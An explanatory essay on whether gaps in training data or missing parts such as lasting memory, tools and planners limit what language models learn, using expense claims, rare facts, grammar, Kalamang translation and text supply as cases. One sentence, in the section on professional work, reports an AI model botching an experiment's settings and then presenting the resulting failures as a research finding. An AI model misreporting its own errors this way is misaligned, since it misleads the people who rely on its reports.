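# Missing training data and missing tools as limits on what language models can learn

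## What could stop a language model from learning a skill?

Language models, the programs underlying chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next and get most of their abilities from examples. By late 2026, systems built on them were proving new theorems but still failing at much ordinary office work. One possible reason is that nobody has recorded the data a model would need to learn the work. Another is that the model may lack a part the work requires, such as a memory that lasts beyond the session. These problems need different remedies. A company that pays for more recordings will gain little if the problem is a missing memory.

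### How a model gets its abilities

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model processes a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a unit slightly shorter, on average, than an English word). When a prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

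Later training fits the model to particular kinds of work. Some of it uses demonstrations, often from paid experts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. When an automatic check supplies the score, such as whether a program passes its tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model practices in an RL environment, a simulated setting with tasks and a grader, and each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. Developers also use synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model or a program. Repeatedly training on model output can make a model's own output less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse.

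A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Anything new has to fit in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and the model loses that text when the session ends. It can still learn a task from a manual or a few examples in the window, which is called in-context learning. Continual learning would let a model gain lasting knowledge and skills after release without losing what it already had. Bengio and colleagues listed it in February 2026 as an emerging area of development.

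Engineers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or a mouse and keyboard. The connecting software is called scaffolding, or a harness, and a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent.

### An expense claim

Most employees can file expenses in their company's own software, but the task can involve nearly everything that can hold a model back. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a realistic example in which the agent has to file a claim in ExpenseFlow, an ageing reimbursement portal. It must read the account codes and upload rules in a PDF guide, find receipts and e-tickets in Gmail, match them to bank charges, and get the employee's details from an earlier expense report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and only the employee can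 explain why, so the agent has to ask. It must then review and submit the form.

### Too little data, poor data, or none of the right kind

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay mainly about automated AI research, sorts data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage.

A developer may have the right kind of data but too little of it. Suppose the developer has fifty recordings of people filing claims in ExpenseFlow. A model trained on them might handle a hotel bill and a train ticket but fail on a trip with two currencies. More recordings of the same sort would help, as would better sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Forethought lists poor sample efficiency among the weaknesses of current models, which need much more data than a person does to learn something new.

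In a quality shortage, there may be plenty of recordings, but they show people who pick the nearest account code and never look at the form again. A model trained on these will file claims the same way, and another ten thousand recordings like them will only reinforce the habit. The remedy is to filter out the bad examples, pay skilled people for good ones, or set harder practice tasks. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

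A coverage problem arises when the dataset contains no examples of a skill. Forethought's example is a dataset full of finished Excel models, with no record of the steps people took to build them. Expense claims could easily have the same gap. A model may have trained on thousands of expense policies and completed forms, but on no sequences of clicks through the ExpenseFlow portal. It could then describe a correct claim and still look for the upload button in the wrong menu. Recordings of people using the portal would fix this, though more completed forms would not. A working copy of the portal might also fix it, if the model could practise there and a grader checked each submitted claim. The simplest thing to try is putting the portal's manual in the context window, which may be enough if the manual is good.

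Coverage gaps of this kind are probably common in office work. *OSWorld 2.0* found that organisations seldom publish real workflows, because these involve sensitive data and proprietary software, and that public material leans towards introductory tutorials. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned real workplace sessions into 852 test tasks. They published the method but not the data, because it contains internal company content.

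A lot of the missing data already exists or could easily be recorded, and the obstacle is often permission. Forethought points out that firms selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. The essay treats the physical effort of collection as a minor problem. It estimates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that 300 years would be enough for today's models. Forethought's argument relies on future models that learn from far less data.

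### Parts the model may not have

A language model can't file an expense claim if it has no way to reach the expense portal, no matter how many recordings of people filing claims it has trained on. Without external tools, a model can only write text. Given the receipts, it could write the correct answer for every field, but a person would have to copy the answers into the form. To file the claim itself, the model needs access to the expense system, through a browser or a direct connection, and usually some training in how to use it.

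An agent without lasting memory loses details within a single claim, between finding them and needing them. In the *OSWorld 2.0* task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through the forms, but the exact daily allowances and attachments were no longer right by the time it submitted. The agent also has to relearn things from month to month. If it worked out in March where to find the employee number, it has to work it out again in April. Notes in a file can help with both problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for that model, describes this approach in Codex, the company's coding tool. Earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled, and each summary could drop details. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the older windows. Continual learning would be a more fundamental solution, because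 it would store the experience in the model's weights.

A planner sets out the steps, tracks which depend on which, and changes them when circumstances change. An agent without one may submit the claim before reading the new email. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* missed information that arrived mid-task, and they spent under 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Scaffolding could impose a checklist that blocks submission until every item is done. A separate planning program could go further by using a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action, to avoid clicking a button that locks the form. Alternatively, the model may just need more practice on long tasks, not a separate planner.

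Filing expense claims takes little physical work. A person with a phone can find, flatten and photograph a taxi receipt in a minute. The physical part of housework can't be handed to a person so quickly, so a language model would need a robot and data on how to control it.

In practice, these faults are hard to tell apart. A wrong daily allowance on the form could mean that the agent lost the figure, that it never planned a final check, or that its training data contained no claims this long. Based on logs of the agents' runs, *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures to agents keeping the state of a task only in compressed reasoning, which points to memory. That diagnosis is reasonable, but an experiment that kept the weights fixed and changed only the system around the model would give stronger evidence if it made the fault go away.

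ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI reports 99.9% with its own harness, which changes two settings. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs may not have used identical games. But both runs used the same model, so a shortage of training data cannot explain the 37-point difference.

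### Impossible, expensive, or not yet tried

"AI can't do our expenses" might mean any of three things, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

Saying that a language model can't learn a skill might mean that no amount of data or practice would produce the skill in a system of this kind. Some narrow claims like this are true. Weights that were fixed in January cannot contain the details of a bank account that an employee opened in June. But the system can still get those details from a file of notes, so the limit applies to the weights and not to the whole system. Anyone who calls a skill impossible to learn ought to say what they are assuming the system lacks.

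The speaker may instead mean that a model could learn the skill, but training it would be very expensive. If only forty people use the portal, probably nobody would pay for thousands of recordings of experts using it. Whether this claim holds depends on the price of recordings and how many a model needs, and both can change.

Often the truth is duller, and no developer has yet trained a model on the task.

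A failed test alone shows only that one model in one set-up did not do the task. To support the claim that a skill takes a lot of data to learn, researchers need to measure how performance improves as data is added. To support the claim that a model can't learn the skill at all, they need stronger evidence, such as an argument based on the system's structure, or a failure that persists however much data and practice the model gets.

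Lists of what AI cannot do can quickly go out of date, as happened in mathematics. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues included problems that require novel insight among the things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. They presented this as a description of the systems available then, not as a permanent limit. By September, GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

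### What people still do better in late 2026

Mathematics is no longer among the skills that language models struggle to learn. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a new record on a combined index of mathematics tests. Models have also learned much of programming, though less completely. The same model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Neither subject lacked suitable training material, since written examples are abundant in both and a computer can check many of the answers.

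Language models often fall short on whole pieces of professional work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research group, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria in October, and every task would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of paid freelance projects, from architecture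 to animation. In mid-2026, human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

People also remain better at long jobs spread over several applications, such as the expense claim. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of the tasks in June, although the same model scored 83.5% on an older test with much shorter tasks. On jobs that take a skilled person more than about two and three-quarter hours, the completion rate fell to zero. Length explains only part of the difficulty, since just 11.1% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were easy for agents too. GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6%, but that score gives credit for partly finished tasks and leaves out those that need the internet. The nearest June figure is 54.8%, so there was probably real progress, but less than the rise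 from 20.6% suggests. Details scattered over several sources cause trouble on another benchmark too. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in August that the top model met every requirement on just 3% of tasks, and that the stronger models tended to miss such details.

Taste and judgement are harder to score. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style, but it produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean one. Models do seem able to learn some tasks from a handful of examples, since GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The difference may be that a game gives feedback after every move, which a house style doesn't.

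The evidence on perception and physical work is older. In April, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at 50.1% on reading analogue clocks, against 90.1% for people, though newer models may have narrowed that gap. In February, Bengio and colleagues listed housework among the things AI could not do. In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That comparison excludes physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. Even within those computer tasks, Mollick found areas where the model fell well behind people, and noted that simple errors no longer explain these gaps, which makes them harder to describe.

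## Which skills are poorly covered by existing data?

It is hard to prove that missing data causes a model's weakness, but researchers have several ways to test for it. They can count how often the relevant material occurs in the training data and check whether accuracy rises with the count. They can remove the material, retrain the model, and see whether the skill disappears, or add a small amount of the right material and see whether the skill appears. They can also extrapolate from how accuracy grows with model size to estimate whether bigger models would learn the skill from existing data.

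Facts are the easiest place to start, because a researcher can search a training set for a fact.

### Rare facts: counting, deleting and extrapolating

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and used name-recognition software to count the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, across 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough, because only 33% of the 300 matched documents the researchers read contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant.

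Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents covered the relevant fact, and over 55% when ten thousand did. Smaller models and other model families showed the same pattern.

Rare facts might differ from common ones in ways other than document count, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran a deletion experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large English web dataset. Then they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document matching those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few. This is better evidence of cause than the counts alone, but the deletions removed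 about 30% of the dataset, so the second model also had less training overall, which probably explains some of the drop.

For the extrapolation, the researchers took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and compared BLOOM models of different sizes. Accuracy closely followed the formula a × log(N) + b (R² = 0.98), where N is the number of parameters and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds the same number of percentage points. By this formula, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than a quintillion parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, one quadrillion. Neither estimate is very reliable, because on a logarithmic scale a slight change in slope changes the predicted size enormously. But at either size, scaling alone was not a practical remedy in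 2022.

More web text did not look promising either. Kandpal and colleagues expected a dataset five times larger to bring only small gains, and they found that separately collected datasets were mostly alike in which facts they covered heavily and which they covered thinly.

Looking the fact up worked much better, because the models could use the information once they had it. When the researchers gave them the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply and rare facts became easier than common ones. An ordinary search program that fetched three paragraphs also helped, most of all on rare facts.

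### Rare facts in 2025 and 2026

Models now recall far more without looking anything up. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has also reported gains on AA-Omniscience, a harder recall test whose main score penalises wrong answers. In November 2025, even the best models had main scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, which ignores the penalty, at 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 79% accuracy and a main score of 67.

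These tests use different questions from Kandpal's, so they don't check the 2022 forecast directly. But they suggest it was too pessimistic, since models with far fewer than a quadrillion parameters have become much better at recalling hard facts. Researchers disagree about what caused the improvement and what would improve recall further.

Recall of obscure facts depends partly on model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests it with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A hard question might ask for the field and one real paper or co-author of a computer scientist whose work has been cited a few dozen times. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Release date made no measurable difference once Li accounted for size. A small model from 2026 may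 reason as well as a much larger one from 2023, but it doesn't recall more facts than an older model of its own size. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum opened, and each parameter can store only a few bits.

Li's selection of questions probably makes the link with model size look stronger than it is. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that such questions are usually ambiguous. Some surely were, but the rule also removes evidence against the conclusion. The rule matters less for the finding about release dates.

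In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) think the main problem is now recall. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage, in several wordings and in both directions (where a band played its first show, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly 26–34% when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% even when they could reason first.

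Recall failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages in the sample, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited. It could immediately recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. So a wrong answer about something obscure doesn't prove that the model never learned it, and a graph of accuracy against document counts doesn't show whether the model failed to learn a fact or failed to recall it.

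The studies disagree partly because they tested different facts. Wikipedia is a standard training source, and for facts that appear there, coverage no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the best models. Many of Li's harder questions come from databases of researchers and institutions that few web pages mention. Leading models answered only about 22–28% of the questions in the most obscure tier correctly, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. For facts like these, models probably still have too little training text and too little capacity to store it.

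In practice, search hides much of this gap in stored knowledge. Models with tools answer nearly every question in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) correctly. A later section covers how far tools can replace stored knowledge.

### Grammar: adding a little of what is missing

Adding material takes less work than deleting it from a huge dataset. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) added material to find out why models that write fluent English still misjudge certain sentences.

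The BLiMP test has pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The test covers 67 constructions, and models do very well on some and worse than chance on others. Training on more text doesn't reliably improve the weak scores. Llama-3 70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and still scored 49.6% on sentences like "It's herself that Ann blamed."

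Renduchintala and Bhatia trained GPT-2 Small, an old design with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text. They picked the nine constructions on which it scored lowest, all below 50%. For each one, they trained a new model, replacing 1% of the web text with documents that a larger model had written to include the construction. Most of that 1% was ordinary prose, and only about 3,000 sentences contained the construction. They also trained a control model with 1% synthetic text that didn't target any particular construction.

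The examples in this table are illustrations of each construction, not items from the test.

| Example of the construction | Web text only | 1% untargeted text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests that Ann invited have ever complained. | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Every guest was there complaining. | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| Ann knows what the guests that complained wanted. | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
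| Has Ann ever complained? | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| It's herself that Ann blamed. | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Who did Ann's inviting the guests annoy? | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| Ann has invited which guests? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Which guests did Ann invite and Tom ignore? | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| The woman who invited the guests blamed herself. | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine constructions improved, although two of those stayed below chance. The exception was the last one, where the model has to connect "herself" to "woman" even though "guests" is closer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the distance and the distracting noun make this construction hard to learn, and that it may need many more examples.

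Sometimes a tiny amount of data was enough. Including about 30 sentences like "It's herself that Ann blamed" in a training set of 100 million tokens raised accuracy on that construction from 37.2% to 72.3%. The network itself was unchanged, so its design can't have caused the low accuracy. A developer could fix a gap like this with very little data, but would first have to know about it.

The smaller gains are less convincing because scores also moved a lot without targeted help. Untargeted text lowered accuracy on "Every guest was there complaining" by almost 11 points. The score on a construction outside the nine rose from 55.1% to 92.7% in a model whose extra text targeted something else. A gain of 12 or 13 points could therefore be partly luck, and several training runs for each construction would give a better estimate. The synthetic sentences also follow the same templates as the test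 sentences, so a model could have picked up a familiar word order without learning the general rule.

The researchers tested only one small network, so a modern model might not respond the same way. But the experiment is good evidence that the data was the problem for at least a few constructions.

### Languages with little text

Most languages have far less text than the English constructions above. Kalamang, a Papuan language, has almost none on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model must translate between English and Kalamang using only reference material in its context window. *Cartridges* (2025) describes this material as a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences.

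*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the early results for translation into Kalamang. They are scored with chrF, which compares short strings of letters in a translation with those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original study reached 45.8, and a human linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book into its context window, scored 59.1.

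In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) questioned earlier signs that a model could learn a language by reading a textbook. They separated the book's translated example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of grammar. Then they gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and scored the results with a variant of chrF that also takes word order into account.

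When translating into English, the model scored 34.4 with the whole book, 34.7 with only the examples, and 27.5 with only the explanations. The examples make up less than a fifth of the text. When translating from English, it scored 34.4 with the whole book and 30.8 with only the examples, but most of that gap closed when the researchers laid the examples out more clearly. Scores tended to be higher when more of the words in the test sentences also appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model was using the grammatical explanations to translate.

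They also had doubts about the comparison with the linguist. The original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the linguist may have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

Shaw and colleagues got a similar result with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers but little digital text. Translated sentences helped the most, and the grammar book was not enough by itself. Human judges found that the models were better at conveying meaning than at producing natural sentences.

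Training can make a model better at translating with the help of dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models this material for a group of rarely written languages and rewarded them for translations with high chrF scores. On five unrelated languages that weren't in the training, a 4-billion-parameter model's average chrF score rose from 18 to 27. A copy trained to imitate correct translations instead fell to 9, although it did better than the rewarded model on the training languages. It seems to have memorised those languages and become worse at using a dictionary.

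Here too, the grammar passages mattered least. For translation into Kalamang, removing them from both training and testing lowered the model's score by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the translated sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may learn more from an explanation. For now, supplying worked examples is the safer way to fill a coverage gap through the context window. For the expense portal, a few completed claims might help more than a chapter of rules.

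Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports warnings from Chinese experts that developers are running short of good Chinese text. By one count, Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English and 5% for Japanese. China produces far more writing than that share suggests, but much of it is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers. In June 2026, the Chinese government announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 in fields from manufacturing to healthcare.

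This shortage is mostly a problem of access, and 1.3% of the web is still far more text than one grammar book. The shortage may well make Chinese models worse at some things, but identifying those things requires testing the models, because a share of web pages doesn't show which skills are missing.

### Visual and spatial reasoning

A model may also fail at an image task because of its image encoder, the separate component that many models use to turn a picture into numbers the language model can process. If the encoder discards the exact angle of a clock's minute hand, the language model can't recover it, however much it has learned about clocks.

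The best model in Stanford HAI's April figures read analogue clocks correctly about half the time. Missing data could explain this, because advertisers usually set watches to about ten past ten, so a dataset could hold millions of clock faces and still show very few different times. A poor image encoder could explain it equally well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests factual accuracy more broadly, in several settings, and Google DeepMind reports that models generally did worst in the one involving images. Those scores don't show which explanation is right either, since a model could have misread the picture or not known the fact.

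To find out why a model misreads clocks, researchers could first describe the positions of the hands in words and see whether the model can then tell the time. If it can, the problem is getting the information out of the picture. They could next keep the encoder fixed and train the rest of the model on a few thousand clock faces showing every possible time. A large improvement on new clocks would mean that the encoder had already been passing on the necessary detail and the model had lacked practice. If nothing improved, the encoder would be the most likely cause.

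Training data for reading clocks is easy to make because a program can draw any number of clocks and label each with the correct time. If training on these images does fix the problem, the gap has lasted only because no developer made the effort to close it. Examples for judging from a photograph whether a sofa will fit through a door are harder to produce, because someone has to measure the sofa and the door or build a realistic simulation of both.

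### Rare, or just difficult?

A skill that seldom appears in training data may also be hard to learn for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues considered this possibility for facts by comparing their results with the accuracy of people who were given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so the rare questions were not harder to understand. The models also did well when given the right paragraph, which supports the same conclusion.

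With grammar, it is much harder to rule out the possibility that the task is too difficult for the model. Sentences like "The woman who invited the guests blamed herself" might be too rare in web text, too complicated for a small network, or both. If 3,000 extra examples don't help, 300,000 still might. Improvement after adding data is therefore good evidence that data was lacking, but a lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the cause lies elsewhere.

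The choice of test questions can also skew the results. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the original questions were ones that were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering favoured some that newer models got wrong. Such a test makes the gap in factual knowledge look larger than it would on a random sample of facts. It can also exaggerate progress, because a new model that misses different facts will score higher even if it has learned no more facts overall.

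Some knowledge is hard to check. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected web pages. These sources supported 68.4% of the sampled claims and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 30.5%. The unconfirmed claims could be rare knowledge or plausible inventions, and a researcher can't easily tell which when so little has been written on the subject.

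Most of the skills that people want from an assistant are even less suited to these methods. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't count anything. Even with full access, searching for a pair of names wouldn't find every example of someone noticing that a figure looks wrong and going back to check it. Much of that behaviour in office work was never recorded, so there are no examples of it to delete from the training data. Researchers can still add examples and see what improves, but someone has to create them first.

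## Is human text running out, and can models learn from less?

Much office work is missing from training data because nobody recorded it. Developers also risk eventually using up all the good text that people did write. That would matter less if models could learn from as little text as people seem to need.

### Counting the usable text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected language models to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

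Their calculation starts with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their own estimate, from a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

Most of that text is poor. Villalobos and colleagues judged from experiments with filtered web text that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the total without making their models noticeably worse. They then raised their estimate of the usable supply, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Earlier work suggested that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much text, but they capped the benefit at 5 times because the higher figures would require a very wasteful training run.

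As a rough check, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and counting those three times gives about 300 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion therefore probably represents only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The 90% confidence interval for the usable stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, partly because Google's index could hold from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. A separate method, based on how much internet users write, gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, but that figure includes pages that search engines can't reach and isn't adjusted for quality.

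In 2022 the researchers counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to have used it all by 2024. Their estimate then grew thirtyfold in two years, mainly because new experiments showed that well-filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can usefully train on the same text more than once. Similar findings could change the estimate again.

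To estimate when human text would run out, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of training set size, one based on past growth in the sets and the other on growth in computing power. The largest set in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, the largest set would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, which fits their median date of 2028.

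The date also depends on how developers use their computing power. With a fixed amount, they can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Performance is best at about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as compute-optimal. But small models are cheaper to run, so developers often use far more text than that, which is called overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about ten times the compute-optimal amount. By this estimate, the text would run out in 2027 if every developer overtrained fivefold, and in 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold.

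Running out of human text would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep making models bigger while training them on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off.

### Training sets in 2026

Published training sets have grown more slowly than the 2024 trend. If the largest had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would have held almost 60 trillion tokens by mid-2026. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, used about 40 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its dataset has just over 32 trillion tokens and that it trained its larger model on 33 trillion, so it can have repeated very little of the data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion.

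Epoch AI gives a faster growth rate for language datasets, 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion in 2024 would grow to use up the 300 trillion around the start of 2027. None of these published datasets is close to that size. But the leading American companies generally don't disclose the size of theirs, so their models could be using much more.

The slower growth could mean that developers are already short of good text, or that they have found that more of it doesn't help much. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) considers reports that bigger pre-training runs had been disappointing. Most people blamed a shortage of decent text, but the public evidence was also consistent with low returns from adding more decent text.

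Some developers now use synthetic text for much of their training data. The Institute of Foundation Models, in Abu Dhabi, trained four of its *K2-Horizon* (2026) models on a shared dataset of 22 trillion tokens, and reports that it generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training. This may be a sign that human text is running short, or worked solutions to maths problems may just be more useful than another trillion tokens of web pages.

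Machine-written text also makes the web a less dependable source. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced, automatically generated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, so the stock of usable text may not grow as the web does. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that a data shortage could slow AI progress before 2030.

### Withheld text, images and video

Anyone can read the 300 trillion tokens of text, but AI developers may not have permission to use all of it. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, or forbid crawling in the terms of service. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checked the websites behind C4, a widely used training dataset. Robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the dataset's text, but 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms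 of service restricted 45% of the dataset.

Restrictions like these would not change the date much. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing half the stock brings the date forward by less than ten months. The bigger loss may be in coverage, because a well-maintained news site or reference work can be the only good source on a subject. Restricted text may still be used, though, because robots.txt is only a request and developers can pay for a licence.

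Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their estimate because they thought that legal problems would prevent large-scale use and that the messages were divided among rival companies.

Images and video could add a lot of data, at least by volume. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, assuming about 30 tokens for each image or second of video. They give no range for either figure and don't adjust for poor quality or repetition.

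It's also unclear how much a language model would learn from video. Even a million hours of street footage would contain very little information about contract law. But video may be especially useful where little text is available, and screen recordings of office work are one example.

### People learn from far less text

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that models are extremely inefficient learners and have hardly improved. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's training set of 33 trillion tokens is about 165,000 times the human figure, if a word counts as one token.

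That comparison doesn't account for how much more the models learn. Nobody reaches adulthood knowing organic chemistry, Portuguese tax law and forty programming languages, and some of those trillions of tokens go toward that breadth. So Patel also compares single skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's whole childhood counts as training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. But to teach a model an office skill such as tidying up a Word document, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

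Critics reply that most of these comparisons are unfair because the person already knows so much. Before the first driving lesson, a teenager can already judge distances, recognise a cyclist and guess what a child with a ball might do, so the 20 hours only have to cover what is new.

Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on this kind of knowledge by removing the clues that players normally use from a simple platform game. In some versions, they replaced recognisable objects such as ladders and monsters with plain blocks. In others, they added distracting blocks, disguised the surfaces a player could stand on, made similar objects look different, or turned the whole game on its side.

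People finished the original game in under two minutes. They took over 20 minutes when the researchers hid the main visual clues together, and many explored almost at random and resorted to memorising moves. A reinforcement learning agent played a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding the meaning of objects made little difference to it, because it had started with no information about what objects such as ladders were for. It did slow down when similar objects no longer looked alike.

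Prior knowledge made people more than ten times faster at this game. That probably understates its effect, since even the hardest version left them with a basic grasp of space and cause and effect. But players learned what ladders are for during childhood, so a fair comparison has to include those years. The experiment explains why people can learn a new game with so little practice, but not how they learn so much in the years before.

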